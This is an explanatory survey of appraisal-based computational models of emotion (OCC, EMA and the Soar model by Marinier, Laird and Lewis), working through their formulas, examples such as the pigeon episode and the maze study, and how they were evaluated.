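# Appraisal-based emotion in cognitive architectures: OCC, EMA, Soar and whether general agents need emotion

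## What is appraisal, and how did the OCC model make emotion programmable?

Computational models of emotion are programs that give an artificial agent states resembling joy, fear or anger and use those states to shape what the agent expresses or does. Many implement appraisal theory, the view in psychology that emotions arise when people appraise events, meaning that they evaluate them in relation to their goals, expectations and abilities. The OCC model, named after Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, dates from 1988 and became the usual starting point for programmers. Two later models tie appraisal more closely to the rest of an agent's thinking: EMA, by Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch, and a model that Robert Marinier, John Laird and Richard Lewis built inside the Soar architecture and published in 2009.

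This work addresses whether a general agent must have something like emotion or whether emotion is an optional addition. The answer depends a good deal on what these programs compute. "Emotion" here means a functional state, a set of values inside a program that other parts of the program can use. Whether the program feels anything is a separate question, though Ortony, Clore and Collins, who developed the OCC model, had a view on it.

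### Cognitive architecture

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories, processes and learning mechanisms meant to support every task an agent performs. The programmer adds knowledge about particular tasks without changing the architecture. Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013) name Soar and ACT-R as examples in *Computational Modeling of Emotion* and propose that researchers build their emotion models in such architectures.

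In Soar, for example, working memory holds what the agent currently perceives, believes and is trying to do. Its knowledge of how to act is stored as if–then rules, and every rule whose conditions match working memory fires in parallel. Some rules add inferences, such as that a boiling kettle contains hot water. Others propose operators, which are units of deliberate thought or action such as pouring the water or fetching a cup, and others add preferences among the proposed operators. Once no new rule matches, a fixed procedure weighs the preferences and selects a single operator. More rules then carry it out by changing working memory or sending a command to the agent's body, and the next decision cycle begins. If the preferences do not settle the choice, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse.

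In Soar, many rules can fire at once, but the agent selects only one operator at a time. A designer who wants to add emotion has to decide which process produces it, where in memory to store the result, and whether it affects which operator is selected.

### One event, several emotions

The basic claim of appraisal theory is that a person's emotion depends on how they construe an event, not on the event alone. *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (2nd ed., 2022), by Ortony, Clore and Collins, illustrates this with the football World Cup final. The same result elates the winning players and their supporters and devastates the losers, because the two sides have opposite goals and so construe it in opposite ways.

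Among other theories of emotion, discrete theories posit a small number of innate emotions, and dimensional theories place each feeling at a point in a space with axes such as pleasure and arousal. Popescu, Broekens and van Someren chose appraisal for the computer game emotion engine they describe in *GAMYGDALA* because they needed to know when and how an event leads to an emotion. Appraisal also appeals to programmers because, as Marsella and Gratch point out in *Computationally Modeling Human Emotion*, it uses concepts that AI researchers already had ways to represent, namely desire, expectation and cause.

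Ortony and his co-authors prefer to distinguish emotions by how people construe events, rather than by their bodies and faces, because bodily signs tend to appear only when an emotion is strong. Intense anger may bring an uncomfortable warm feeling, but so may embarrassment, and mild irritation usually doesn't. The belief that someone is to blame for harming us is present in anger of every intensity, so it is a better basis for telling anger from fear.

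In the early 1980s the psychologist Robert Zajonc challenged appraisal theory by arguing that feeling often precedes cognition. His evidence included the finding that people come to prefer things they have seen before, even when they cannot remember seeing them. Richard Lazarus replied that Zajonc had wrongly taken cognition to be deliberate and conscious. Ortony, Clore and Collins, who developed OCC, partly side with Lazarus. They hold that many emotions, perhaps most, involve no prior thinking, but that all of them draw on some knowledge. This leaves a programmer free to implement appraisal as a fast, automatic process.

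### The OCC taxonomy

Ortony and colleagues hold that people evaluate events, actions and objects, each against a different kind of mental representation. People judge the consequences of events against their goals, and the central variable is desirability. They judge the actions of agents against standards, often moral ones, and the variable is praiseworthiness. They judge aspects of objects against their tastes, and the variable is appealingness. Each variable can be positive or negative.

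The 1988 model divides these reactions into 22 emotion types:

| What the person focuses on | Group | Emotion types |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences of an event for oneself | Well-being | joy, distress |
| A possible event, then its outcome | Prospect-based | hope, fear, satisfaction, fears-confirmed, relief, disappointment |
| Consequences of an event for someone else | Fortunes-of-others | happy-for, pity, gloating, resentment |
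| The action of an agent | Attribution | pride, shame, admiration, reproach |
| Aspects of an object | Attraction | love, hate |
| An event together with the action that caused it | Compound | gratification, remorse, gratitude, anger |

For emotions about events, OCC first distinguishes consequences for oneself from consequences for another person. If the consequences fall on another person, the emotion depends on whether the event is good or bad for them and whether one is pleased or displeased about it. Gloating, for example, is pleasure at an event that is bad for someone else. If the consequences fall on oneself, the next distinction is whether the event is still a prospect. A desirable prospect gives hope, which becomes satisfaction if the event happens and disappointment if it does not. An undesirable prospect gives fear, which becomes fears-confirmed if the event happens and relief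 if it does not.

In the model, people feel pride at their own praiseworthy actions and shame at their blameworthy ones, and they feel admiration or reproach when others do the same things. *Overview of the Theory* (2022), the book's second chapter, describes compound emotions as the result of focusing on an event and an action at the same time. For example, when a defender's stupid foul concedes a penalty, a supporter of the team feels distress at the event and reproach toward the defender, which together make anger.

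The names in the table are only labels. Ortony and colleagues insist that they have no theory of emotion words, and they define the type labelled "fear" as a negative feeling about an envisaged undesirable event. This definition is useful to programmers because a program can test whether an event is undesirable and still in prospect without containing any concept of fear. They also attached little importance to the number 22. In the 1988 preface, reprinted in the new edition, they call their stopping point "somewhat arbitrary" and say that applying the same principles further would yield finer distinctions.

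### From potential to intensity

In the 1988 model, emotions of the same type can differ in strength, depending on global and local variables. The four global variables, which can affect every emotion, are how real the situation seems, how close it is, how unexpected it is and how aroused the person already was. Local variables affect particular groups of emotions. Hope and fear depend on the event's desirability and likelihood. The four emotions that follow them depend on how strong the earlier hope or fear was, how much effort the person spent trying to cause or prevent the event, and how fully the event came about. Emotions about other people's fortunes depend on how desirable the event is for the other person, how much one likes that person and whether the person deserved it. Pride, admiration and their opposites depend on how far the act departs from what one would expect and, if somebody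 else acted, how closely one identifies with that person. Familiarity affects love and hate.

The book turns this into rules with two steps. If a person envisages an undesirable event, the first rule computes a potential for fear:

$$\text{fear potential} = f(\text{undesirability},\ \text{likelihood},\ \text{global variables})$$

The second compares the potential with a threshold. If the potential is higher, then

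$$\text{fear intensity} = \text{fear potential} - \text{fear threshold}$$

and otherwise the intensity is zero. The threshold allows for the common case in which somebody recognises a bad prospect and feels nothing much about it. It also varies with context, according to Ortony, Clore and Collins (2022), in *Formalization of the Theory and Additional Issues*, so the same news can frighten a person on one day and not on another. The authors leave the function *f* open.

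Suppose a team leads the final by one goal. The numbers here are illustrative, as is the choice of multiplication for *f*, and the global variables stay constant. For a supporter of the leading team, an equaliser has an undesirability of 0.9. Ten minutes from the end its likelihood is 0.2, which gives a fear potential of 0.18. This is below the threshold of 0.20, so the supporter is not afraid. When the referee awards the other side a penalty, the likelihood rises to 0.8 and the fear potential to 0.72. Subtracting the threshold gives a fear intensity of 0.52.

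The goalkeeper saves the penalty. The prospect is now false, so the relief rule applies instead of the fear rule. If the relief potential equals the earlier fear potential, 0.72, and the threshold for relief is 0.30, the supporter feels relief at 0.42. The goalkeeper also put effort into preventing the goal. If that adds 0.10 to the potential, the goalkeeper feels relief at 0.52. For a supporter of the other team, the penalty was a desirable prospect. With mirrored numbers, the same rules give hope at 0.52 and, after the save, disappointment at 0.42.

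The arithmetic is easy to program, but producing its inputs is harder. Somebody had to supply the 0.9 and the 0.8, and establish that a penalty affects the supporter's goals at all.

### What the authors thought they were building

The 1988 book presents a theory of how emotion types differ, and its *Introduction* describes the work as "primarily an undertaking in theoretical psychology". Ortony, Clore and Collins wanted the theory to be precise enough for computational models, but they did not expect those models to have emotions. They set aside the question of whether computers can feel. They held that subjective experience is central to emotion, so a computer could not have emotions unless it was conscious, and they thought machines probably cannot be conscious. They still thought that many AI programs would benefit from being able to reason about emotion.

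The second edition keeps the strict use of the word and treats emotions as necessarily conscious experiences, although their causes may be unconscious. By that standard, the 0.52 in the penalty example describes what a supporter would feel, and a program doesn't have the emotion just because it computes the number for itself. Ortony, Donald Norman and William Revelle draw a related distinction in a chapter where they treat feelings as components of emotions, but without the cognitive content that emotions have. A program built on OCC represents that content and could do so without the feeling.

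The number of types did change, from 22 to 24, which the authors offer as proof that the theory is easy to modify, and they treat intensity in much more detail. They also replaced the "eliciting conditions" of 1988 with "emergence conditions". The older term suggested that emotions already exist and need only a trigger. They now regard emotions as more like thoughts, which people construct, often without realising it. Clore and Ortony had already taken this position in a 2013 article on psychological construction, which treats appraisals as the aspects of a situation that distinguish one emotion from another rather than as triggers. Programmers had mostly read the rules the older way, as instructions to produce an emotion whenever certain conditions hold.

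### OCC in working programs

Popescu and colleagues judge Clark Elliott's Affective Reasoner, from the early 1990s, to be the most complete implementation of the OCC model, and credit it with twenty-four emotion types. Each agent has goals, standards and preferences, and one event can produce several emotions in it. Each agent also keeps a model of the others, including their presumed feelings, which the fortunes-of-others emotions require. The program then discards actions that do not suit the agent's emotional state and chooses from the rest. Elliott also extended the taxonomy. His table *Emotion Categories* (1998) defines jealousy as resentment over a goal that only one party can have, and envy as resentment over a goal that both could have.

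W. Scott Neal Reilly's Em, from the same decade, gave emotions to characters in interactive stories. One of its rules creates distress of intensity X when a goal of importance X fails. Reilly had to add several things that a running character needs. Intensities decay at different rates. Hope and fear fade slowly while the outcome is uncertain and vanish when it arrives. A character reacts less strongly to an event it thought 90 per cent likely than to a complete surprise. Each goal has separate values for success and failure, so failure can weigh more. Em also combines emotions logarithmically, so small ones roughly add up while large ones add less and less.

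GAMYGDALA, the game engine, is minimal by contrast. The developer gives the characters goals and annotates each event with its effect on those goals. This avoids specifying an emotion for every character and every event, which might need 10,000 entries in a game with 50 characters and 200 events. The engine derives the emotions, lets them decay and passes them to the game, which controls how they are used. It uses only the part of OCC that concerns goals and desirability, and leaves out standards and tastes. Popescu and colleagues compare it to a physics engine, which also needs only a few properties for each object. This is practical for games, but the developer does most of the appraising.

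OCC permits this because it doesn't specify how a person arrives at an appraisal. Ortony and colleagues call it a theory of structures rather than processes, and they leave the question of how people come to see a situation one way or another to psychology in general. Much of the difficulty lies in that question. Marsella, Gratch and Petta point out in *Computational Models of Emotion* that appraisal theories often make anger depend on blame but rarely explain how a person assigns blame, which can be a complicated process. To blame the defender in the final, an agent would have to work out whether the foul was deliberate and whether the defender could have avoided it. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026) still lists the computation of appraisal variables among the main obstacles in the field.

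Programmers fill the gap with their own assumptions, which makes the results hard to assess. In *Formalizing Cognitive Appraisal*, Broekens and DeGroot complain that people accept most models if the agent's behaviour looks right. When it looks wrong, nobody can tell whether the fault is in the code or the theory, and the programmer may adjust the code until the behaviour improves. They recommend writing the theory in a formal notation first, so that programmers can check the program against it.

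OCC also explains little about how emotions change over time. During an acting rehearsal that Marsella and Gratch happened to record, a dove flew in through a window. By their interpretation, one actor was surprised, drew back in fear, readied an umbrella as a weapon and then moved to help the bird, all within about 2.6 seconds. OCC can classify each of those states, but it has no mechanism for changing the actor's appraisal of the bird from threat to victim. The decay functions in Em and GAMYGDALA would not do this either, since they only weaken an existing emotion.

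The OCC rules also don't specify what an emotion does next. The book discusses effects on attention, memory and coping, but its rules go only as far as calculating an emotion's intensity. Elliott used that intensity to filter actions and Reilly used it to influence a character's behaviour, but both had to design the link between emotion and behaviour themselves. An agent that gives up a goal because it is afraid, or revises a belief to escape guilt, needs a path from the emotion back to the goals and beliefs that produced it. Marsella and Gratch made that path central to EMA, which began with a mapping based on OCC and later moved away from it.

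## How does EMA compute emotions from an agent's plans and beliefs?

EMA, short for Emotion and Adaptation, follows a theory that the psychologists Craig Smith and Richard Lazarus published in 1990. In their account, a person interprets how events bear on their goals, appraisal sums up that interpretation, and coping responds to the result. A person may cope by changing the world, such as by carrying out a plan, or by changing the interpretation, such as by giving up a goal. Either change leads to a new appraisal. For example, someone distressed by an event may shift the blame onto a colleague, and the next appraisal then produces anger.

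In *EMA*, Marsella and Gratch (2009) describe the program they built around this cycle on top of Soar. Operators that update a belief, a plan or an intention run one at a time, each within about 50 milliseconds. Appraisal runs alongside them, automatically and in parallel.

### The causal interpretation

EMA appraises a data structure called the causal interpretation, which corresponds to the contents of working memory. It holds past events, the present state of the world and possible future actions. The present state is a set of propositions, such as that the agent has an umbrella or that a bird is approaching. Actions have preconditions and effects. For example, to drive off a bird with an umbrella, the agent must have raised the umbrella and be far enough away to swing it. The effect is that the bird stops approaching. Links between actions record whether one enables or prevents another.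 Perception, planning and language processing all write their results into this structure, so EMA can appraise past and planned events in the same way.

The structure also contains probabilities and utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent wants or dislikes a state. Gratch and Marsella, in *Technical Details of a Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* (2004), give this rule for an effect of an action that has not yet begun:

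$$P(\text{effect}) = P(\text{effect if executed}) \times P(\text{action intended}) \times \prod P(\text{precondition})$$

Suppose a swing of the umbrella would stop the bird 80 per cent of the time and the agent fully intends to swing. If the umbrella is 90 per cent likely to be up in time and the distance is 50 per cent likely to be right, the swing has a 36 per cent chance of working (0.8 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.5). This calculation treats the preconditions as independent, which Gratch and Marsella accept as a first approximation.

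Many states matter only as means to an end, and EMA works out their value from the plan. For a subgoal *s* that contributes to goals *g*,

$$U(s) = \sum_{g} U(g) \times \frac{P(g)}{P(s)} \times \left[1 - P_{\text{ach}}(s)\right]$$

where $P_{\text{ach}}(s)$ is the chance of achieving the subgoal if it is not yet true. Take a traveller who values reaching New York at 100 and has to change planes in Chicago. With illustrative probabilities of 0.72 for New York and 0.9 for Chicago, the rest of the journey has a 0.8 chance of going well. If $P_{\text{ach}}$ for Chicago is 0.5, being in Chicago is worth 100 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 40. A cancelled flight to Chicago can therefore distress a traveller who has no interest in Chicago. The programmer still has to supply the actions, the probabilities and the value of New York, but doesn't have to annotate the cancellation as bad news.

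### From many appraisals to one response

Detectors run continuously over the causal interpretation and create an appraisal frame for each proposition that has utility for some agent or could affect something that does. The frame records whose perspective EMA is taking, how desirable and how likely the proposition is, and whether any known action could have predicted it. It also records who deserves credit or blame, whether the agent could alter the outcome (controllability), and whether someone or something else could (changeability). Because the detectors only match patterns in the causal interpretation, EMA appraises an action's good and bad effects at the same time.

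EMA then labels each frame:

| Emotion | Pattern in the appraisal frame |
|---|---|
| Surprise | low expectedness |
| Hope | desirable, likelihood below 1 |
| Joy | desirable, likelihood 1 |
| Fear | undesirable, likelihood below 1 |
| Sadness | undesirable, likelihood 1 |
| Anger | undesirable, another agent responsible, controllability not low |
| Guilt | undesirable for someone else, self responsible |

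One frame can have several emotion labels. For example, an unexpected benefit produces both joy and surprise. The labels are mainly a convenience for tasks such as choosing a facial expression, while the values in the frame determine how the agent copes.

The original mapping came from OCC, in which anger combines distress at an event with reproach for the action behind it. Marsella and Gratch changed the mapping after comparing EMA with data on people. The new rule for anger also requires the agent to have some control over the situation, which brings EMA closer to Lazarus's theory.

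An agent may have many frames at once, and mood affects which of them it acts on. EMA adds up the intensities of all the frames with the same emotion label and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. This value is the emotion's level in the mood, and EMA adds it to the intensity of each frame with that label. Suppose an event produces hope and fear at 0.5 each, while the mood contains 0.2 of hope and 0.6 of fear. The adjusted intensities are 0.7 for hope and 1.1 for fear, so fear is stronger. Mood stands in for bodily and brain processes that Marsella and Gratch did not yet know how to model.

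When an operator runs, it activates the frames attached to the data it reads or changes. The activated frame with the highest adjusted intensity becomes the focus and determines the agent's expression and next coping response.

### Coping

Coping works backwards from the frame in focus to the features of the causal interpretation that produced it, and tries to preserve or change them. Marsella and Gratch group the strategies by what they alter:

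- **Attention:** the agent seeks information about a state or avoids it.
- **Beliefs:** it shifts responsibility to or from another agent, or engages in wishful thinking.
- **Desires:** it cares less about a threatened goal, or places more value on a good side effect of a bad outcome.
- **Intentions:** it plans, asks for help, makes amends, procrastinates, gives up or flees.

Wishful thinking lowers the probability an agent assigns to an undesirable outcome, or raises the probability it assigns to a desirable one, without new evidence. The intensity of a threat depends on its likelihood multiplied by the utility at stake, so the next appraisal yields less fear. Resignation removes an intention, so an agent resigned to missing a deadline stops working to meet it, though it may still want to.

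Several coping strategies may fit the same frame, and EMA adopts them one at a time. It gives priority to planning, acting or seeking information when control is high, and to waiting when the situation may change by itself. When both control and changeability are low, it adjusts the agent's own beliefs, desires or intentions. Psychologists usually separate problem-focused coping, which acts on the world, from emotion-focused coping, which acts on oneself. Marsella and Gratch found the distinction too blurred to program, because forming a plan can make a person feel better even if they never carry it out.

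### The pigeon episode

During a laboratory study of gestures and postures, Marsella and Gratch recorded a pigeon startling an actor who had an umbrella. The actor went from surprise to concern in 2.6 seconds. To reproduce this change, they gave EMA a small model of the scene in which the agent strongly dislikes being injured, mildly dislikes the bird's approach and prefers the bird unharmed.

The simulation begins with a sound that the agent could not have predicted from any known action. The sound's low expectedness produces surprise, and the agent copes by seeking information, turning towards the sound. Two hundred milliseconds later it perceives the bird approaching, which is unexpected and surprises it again.

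The second surprise prompts the agent to consider what might follow. EMA has no general means of inferring another creature's intentions, so a rule written for this scene adds a possible attack to the causal interpretation. The agent appraises injury as undesirable and uncertain. It could strike the bird with the umbrella, but the bird is too close for that to work, so control is low. These appraisals produce fear, and the agent copes by backing away.

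After 300 milliseconds, backing away has put enough distance between them for a swing. The threat is now more controllable, and the agent's emotion changes from fear to anger. The agent plans a strike. It appraises its chances of raising the umbrella as good, which produces hope, and begins to raise it.

Then the bird gets caught in another actor's hair. The probability of an attack drops to zero, which removes the threat of injury. The causal interpretation now includes the bird's injury, which the agent dislikes, and an action that would help the bird. The agent abandons the umbrella and helps the bird. EMA produces this shift, which OCC could not, because the facts that its detectors appraise have changed.

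However, EMA wrongly labels the agent's last emotion, its response to the injured bird, as anger. The actor appeared to feel something closer to empathy. Marsella and Gratch suggest adding rules for emotions felt on another's behalf.

The case illustrates the model but does not test it. Marsella and Gratch chose the propositions, preferences and delays after watching the video, and they acknowledge that the delays gave them "considerable latitude" in fitting it. They could also have encoded the scene in many other ways.

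### Is appraisal ever slow?

Some emotions come almost at once and others only after thought. A common explanation is that there are several kinds of appraisal. Klaus Scherer proposed three levels, which he called innate, learned and deliberative, and a fixed order of checks. A person first assesses whether an event is relevant, then what it implies, then whether they can cope, and finally how it fits their standards. This order saves effort because the person doesn't have to work out the implications of irrelevant events. Smith and Leslie Kirby proposed two processes that run in parallel, a fast one based on memory and a slow one based on reasoning.

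Marsella and Gratch argue that both theories confuse appraisal with inference. In EMA, appraisal is always fast, while perceiving, remembering and reasoning about the situation take time. The actor fears the bird before feeling concern for it because the facts that call for concern enter the causal interpretation later. Marsella and Gratch accept that appraisals usually come in a certain order but deny that the order is fixed.

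All three theories can account for the video. Scherer's four checks line up with surprise, fear, the raised umbrella and concern. In Smith and Kirby's theory, surprise is the fast response, concern is the slow one, and fear and anger are a blend. Marsella and Gratch admit that models with several interacting processes are hard to falsify, because a modeller can adjust the interactions to fit the timing of any particular episode. They say this applies to EMA too, and offer no solution beyond specifying the processes in more detail. Their remaining argument is that EMA is simpler, since it needs only one kind of appraisal. Simplicity is a reasonable basis for choosing a software design but weak evidence about how people appraise events, especially as EMA leaves the slow work to other processes.

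### Comparing EMA with people

Gratch and Marsella had already tested an earlier version of EMA against the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire, a clinical instrument. They described this evaluation in the journal article *Evaluating a computational model of emotion* (2005), which followed their conference paper *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans* (2004). The questionnaire asks people to imagine a stressful episode in three phases and to report how they would feel, appraise the situation and cope in each phase. In one episode, a person cannot find a certificate they urgently need, still cannot find it days later, and finally has to manage without it.

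The episodes follow two patterns, each with a good and a bad ending. In the "aversive" pattern something bad has happened but may be reversible, and in the "loss" pattern something bad may be about to happen. Gratch and Marsella encoded these four cases in EMA by hand. In the aversive cases the agent's chance of repairing the damage fell from 66 to 33 per cent and then became 0 or 100. In the loss cases the chance of the loss rose from 50 to 75 per cent before the outcome was settled. They then compared EMA's output with nine trends typical of healthy adults.

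EMA matched seven trends fully and two in part. For example, as control fell, it shifted from acting and seeking information to avoiding information and giving the goal less weight. Some of this agreement was almost automatic. People are expected to see more control in aversive cases than in loss cases, and Gratch and Marsella had given the agent a remedy only in the aversive ones.

That encoding also caused one of the failures. People's sense of control over a looming loss declines over time, but EMA's agent had none from the start. The other failure was that EMA produced more sadness in the aversive cases than in the loss cases, when it should have produced less. EMA used OCC's definition of distress, which requires the bad event to have already happened, so a looming loss produced only fear. Gratch and Marsella suggested making sadness depend on low control, as Lazarus's theory does. The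 2009 table added control to the conditions for anger but not for sadness, so it would still label a looming loss as fear.

The evaluation also did not cover reappraisal after coping, because Gratch and Marsella did not let the coping strategies EMA proposed affect the next phase. They switched coping off again for a later experiment, because the model could not predict how far coping would shift a player's goals. Gratch, Cheng and Marsella describe that experiment in *The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis* (2015). They had 49 people play the board game Battleship and 78 play a computer game, and secretly rigged both games so that each player took the lead and then lost it. EMA predicted that hope and joy would rise and fall with the player's chances in either game. The results gave some support to the idea that similar appraisals produce similar emotions in different settings.

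### Benefit or resemblance?

In *A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* (2004), Gratch and Marsella argue that appraisal and coping play "an essential role in informing cognition" because appraisal reduces the details of many mental processes to a few general variables that can guide behaviour. Components as different as a planner and a dialogue system can both use information on whether a development is desirable, expected and controllable. Gratch and Marsella used this approach to coordinate the parts of virtual humans, which are simulated characters, for military training.

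They also offer a "more speculative" motive. Emotional influences that look irrational may meet needs that any intelligent system would have. For example, anger and guilt may reduce conflict within a group, and wishful thinking may reflect social drawbacks that a narrower calculation leaves out.

The training system shows that appraisal can coordinate a complex agent, but not that it improves the agent's performance. The questionnaire and game studies measure resemblance to people, which is the right standard for a virtual human. Resemblance is less informative about general agents, because a model of people should include any wishful thinking people engage in, even when underestimating a real threat makes the agent's plans worse.

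## How did Marinier, Laird and Lewis build appraisal into Soar?

EMA runs on top of Soar, but only its coping process depends directly on the appraisals. In *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009) propose a closer connection. They argue that an agent has to compute much of what appraisal theorists describe just to decide what to do next, and that emotion is a by-product of this computation.

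### The argument from PEACTIDM

The argument starts from PEACTIDM, a set of eight functions that Allen Newell, one of Soar's creators, proposed in 1990 as the building blocks of immediate behaviour. Newell meant short tasks in which an agent mostly reacts to its surroundings. In one such task, a person watches two lights and presses the button that matches whichever light comes on:

- **Perceive** receives the raw input from the light.
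- **Encode** turns it into features that the rest of the mind can use.
- **Attend** selects one stimulus for further processing.
- **Comprehend** fits the stimulus into the person's understanding of the situation, here by checking that it is one of the two lights and not a distraction.
- **Tasking** sets the goal, which in this case happens before the light comes on.
- **Intend** chooses a response and predicts its result.
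- **Decode** translates the response into motor commands.
- **Motor** carries them out.

Newell named PEACTIDM's functions but didn't specify the data they work on, such as what information Attend should use to choose among several stimuli or what Comprehend should pass to Intend. Appraisal theories describe variables such as relevance and control in detail but explain much less about how a mind computes them. Marinier, Laird and Lewis use each theory to supply what the other lacks.

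*Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird 2007), a project report that contains an early draft of the paper, illustrates this with a baseball player who sees a fan waving and a ball approaching. Both are sudden and unpredictable, but only the ball matters to someone whose goal is to catch it. Encode therefore has to produce a measure of goal relevance for Attend to use. To respond well, the player also needs to know whether they can make the catch and whether the ball is following its expected path. Comprehend has to produce these appraisals before Intend can use them.

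For the list of variables, Marinier and colleagues turned to Scherer, whose theory has 16 where most have six to eight. They had no strong commitment to Scherer's theory and chose it because it seemed least likely to omit something important. Their program implements 11 of the 16:

| Function | Appraisal variables it produces | Function that uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | suddenness, unpredictability | Attend |
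| Encode | goal relevance, intrinsic pleasantness | Attend |
| Comprehend | conduciveness, control, power, discrepancy from expectation, causal agent, causal motive | Intend |
| Intend | outcome probability | the next Comprehend |

Conduciveness is how much a stimulus helps or hinders the goal. Control and power concern the agent's ability to deal with the stimulus, and discrepancy is the mismatch between what the agent predicted and what it found. The program leaves out unfamiliarity, urgency, the agent's ability to adjust to an outcome, and the two variables that compare an action with internal and external standards.

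Encode consists of Soar rules, so it begins an appraisal frame for every stimulus at the same time. Attend is an operator, so the agent can attend to only one stimulus at a time. The frame of the selected stimulus becomes active, and later appraisals go only into that frame.

This arrangement partly fixes the order of appraisals. Marinier, Laird and Lewis keep Scherer's reason for putting relevance first, which is to save effort, and add that some appraisals must wait for their data. For example, the agent can't register a discrepancy until Comprehend has compared the stimulus with the prediction. Marsella and Gratch had denied that the order is fixed.

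### Intensity in the two-lights task

The active appraisal frame is the agent's emotion. It needs no name, because every combination of values counts as a different emotion, and Marinier and colleagues attach words such as "joy" only to analyse the results. A formula reduces the frame to an intensity between 0 and 1:

$$I = \left[(1-OP)(1-DE) + OP \times DE\right] \times A$$

*OP* is outcome probability, *DE* is discrepancy from expectation, and *A* is the average size of the other numerical variables that have a value. *A* ignores minus signs, so failing an exam can be as intense as passing one. The part in square brackets is a surprise factor, which is high when a confident prediction fails or an unlikely one comes true. Until the agent has checked its prediction, *DE* has no value and *OP* alone replaces the bracketed part.

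The published equation also appears to halve the variables that can be negative before averaging them. The numbers below are calculated with a plain average, as in the paper's worked example. Halving would make the first intensity 0.83 instead of 1.

Before the task begins, the agent predicts with certainty that a light will come on, so *OP* is 1. When the light comes on, suddenness and goal relevance are both 1. Once the agent attends to the light, conduciveness is also 1, because the light lets the agent continue with the task. The average and the intensity are both 1, and the emotion resembles joy. Comprehend then confirms the prediction, which sets *DE* to 0. The surprise factor becomes (0 × 1) + (1 × 0), or 0, and the emotion disappears after about 50 milliseconds.

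Next, Intend issues the command to press the button and predicts, again with certainty, that the light will go out. If it does, the agent has another moment of joy. In a second version, the button has no effect. The light stays on, conduciveness is −1, and the agent has a negative emotion of intensity 1. Comprehend then detects that the prediction was wrong and sets *DE* to 1. The surprise factor is (0 × 0) + (1 × 1), so the negative emotion stays at intensity 1.

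Marinier and his co-authors say these extreme values would suit a world championship of button pressing. An ordinary trial would have lower values. In this example, one emotion fades and another lasts without the kind of decay function that programmers added to OCC.

Marinier, Laird and Lewis acknowledge that they had "little theory or empirical evidence" to guide their intensity formula. They rejected multiplication, which EMA uses, because a single zero would cancel every other variable. But their formula still multiplies by a surprise factor, so if an agent is certain that something terrible will happen and it does, the intensity is zero no matter how much is at stake. In EMA, by contrast, intensity is greatest when the likelihood is 1. Neither rule fits every case, since people grieve over deaths they expected, but some losses upset them more when they come as a shock.

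### Mood and feeling

The Soar model uses mood, a second appraisal frame, to let earlier emotions affect later ones over a longer task. Every value in the mood starts at zero. On each cycle, each value moves 10 per cent of the way towards the corresponding value in the current emotion and also decays by 1 per cent. If the emotion's conduciveness stayed at −1, the mood's conduciveness would be about −0.1 after one cycle and about −0.6 after ten.

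Feeling is the combination of emotion and mood, and it is what the agent perceives in working memory. The program combines the two frames one variable at a time. For a mood value and an emotion value *v*,

$$C = 0.1 \times \operatorname{sign}(S) \times \log_b(|S|+1), \qquad S = \sum_{v} \operatorname{sign}(v)\left(b^{10|v|}-1\right)$$

where *b* is *e* if the two values have the same sign and 1.1 if they have opposite signs. The program caps the result at 1 and −1. Small values with the same sign nearly add up, while large ones give a result close to the larger of the two. Equal and opposite values cancel out.

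Suppose a setback gives the current emotion a conduciveness of −0.5. In a good mood, with a conduciveness of 0.3, the agent's feeling has a conduciveness of about −0.26, roughly half as negative as the emotion. In a bad mood, with a conduciveness of −0.3, the feeling is about −0.51, only slightly more negative than the emotion.

The program combines an emotion and a mood variable by variable, so the resulting feeling can be unlike either. For example, an emotion close to elation and a mood close to anxiety can produce a feeling close to disgust. Marinier and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why people are sometimes confused about their feelings, but they did not test the idea.

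### The maze study

The main test used Eaters, a grid world similar to Pac-Man. The agent has to reach a given square. It can see only the four squares next to it, and it estimates its distance from the goal as if there were no walls. It treats each direction as a separate stimulus.

Suppose the goal lies to the east and a wall blocks the way. East is relevant to the goal. The wall is unpredictable because the agent expects few walls, and unpleasant because the agent dislikes them. Attend makes a random choice weighted towards stimuli with extreme values, so it will probably select east. Comprehend then adds low conduciveness, low control and low power. It also adds high discrepancy, because the agent had predicted a clear path. The agent can't walk through the wall, so it ignores that direction and attends to another.

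The agent also ignores the remaining directions, which all lead away from the goal. With no options left, it turns to Tasking and sets itself the subtask of getting one column further east, in any row. Moving north now counts as a sideways move rather than a step backwards, so the agent can do it. If the agent starts a subtask closer to the goal than it started any earlier one, it rates the subtask as good and appraises conduciveness more positively.

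During a subtask, the agent may also give up if the conduciveness of its feeling is negative. The weight of this option rises exponentially with the intensity of the feeling. Giving up competes with the directions the agent could still attend to, so it becomes more likely as the agent rules those directions out.

Marinier and colleagues ran the agent 1,000 times in each of five mazes. In the four that it could solve, the goal was 44 moves from the start:

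| Maze | Can the agent give up? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open space, no walls in view | No, it never needs a subtask | Always reaches the goal |
| Same route, lined with walls | No, it never needs a subtask | Always reaches the goal, but takes longer |
| Walls and one kink in the path | Yes | Sometimes reaches the goal, sometimes gives up |
| Walls and four subtasks | Yes | Sometimes reaches the goal, sometimes gives up |
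| No route to the goal | Yes | Always gives up |

Harder mazes generally took longer, but the agent gave up slightly sooner in the impossible maze than in the one with four subtasks. In the impossible maze, every subtask after the first was bad, which led to more negative appraisals. Positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in every maze except the impossible one, although the numbers were nearly equal in the failed runs of the third and fourth mazes.

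Marinier, Laird and Lewis infer from these patterns that feelings influence behaviour and that the agent's behaviour is useful. Feelings do influence behaviour, but this follows directly from the program, which makes a negative feeling a condition for giving up. Usefulness is harder to establish. Giving up was the right decision in the impossible maze. In the third and fourth mazes, however, every failure meant the agent had abandoned a goal it could have reached, because a run could end only when the agent reached the goal or gave up. Judging whether the mechanism was worth having would require comparing its benefits and drawbacks with those of another rule, such as quitting after a certain number of bad subtasks.

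Marinier, Laird and Lewis did not compare their agent directly with other approaches, which they considered impossible because nobody had built a similar integration. They also did not report runs of the same agent without emotion, mood and feeling, and they had no human data for these mazes.

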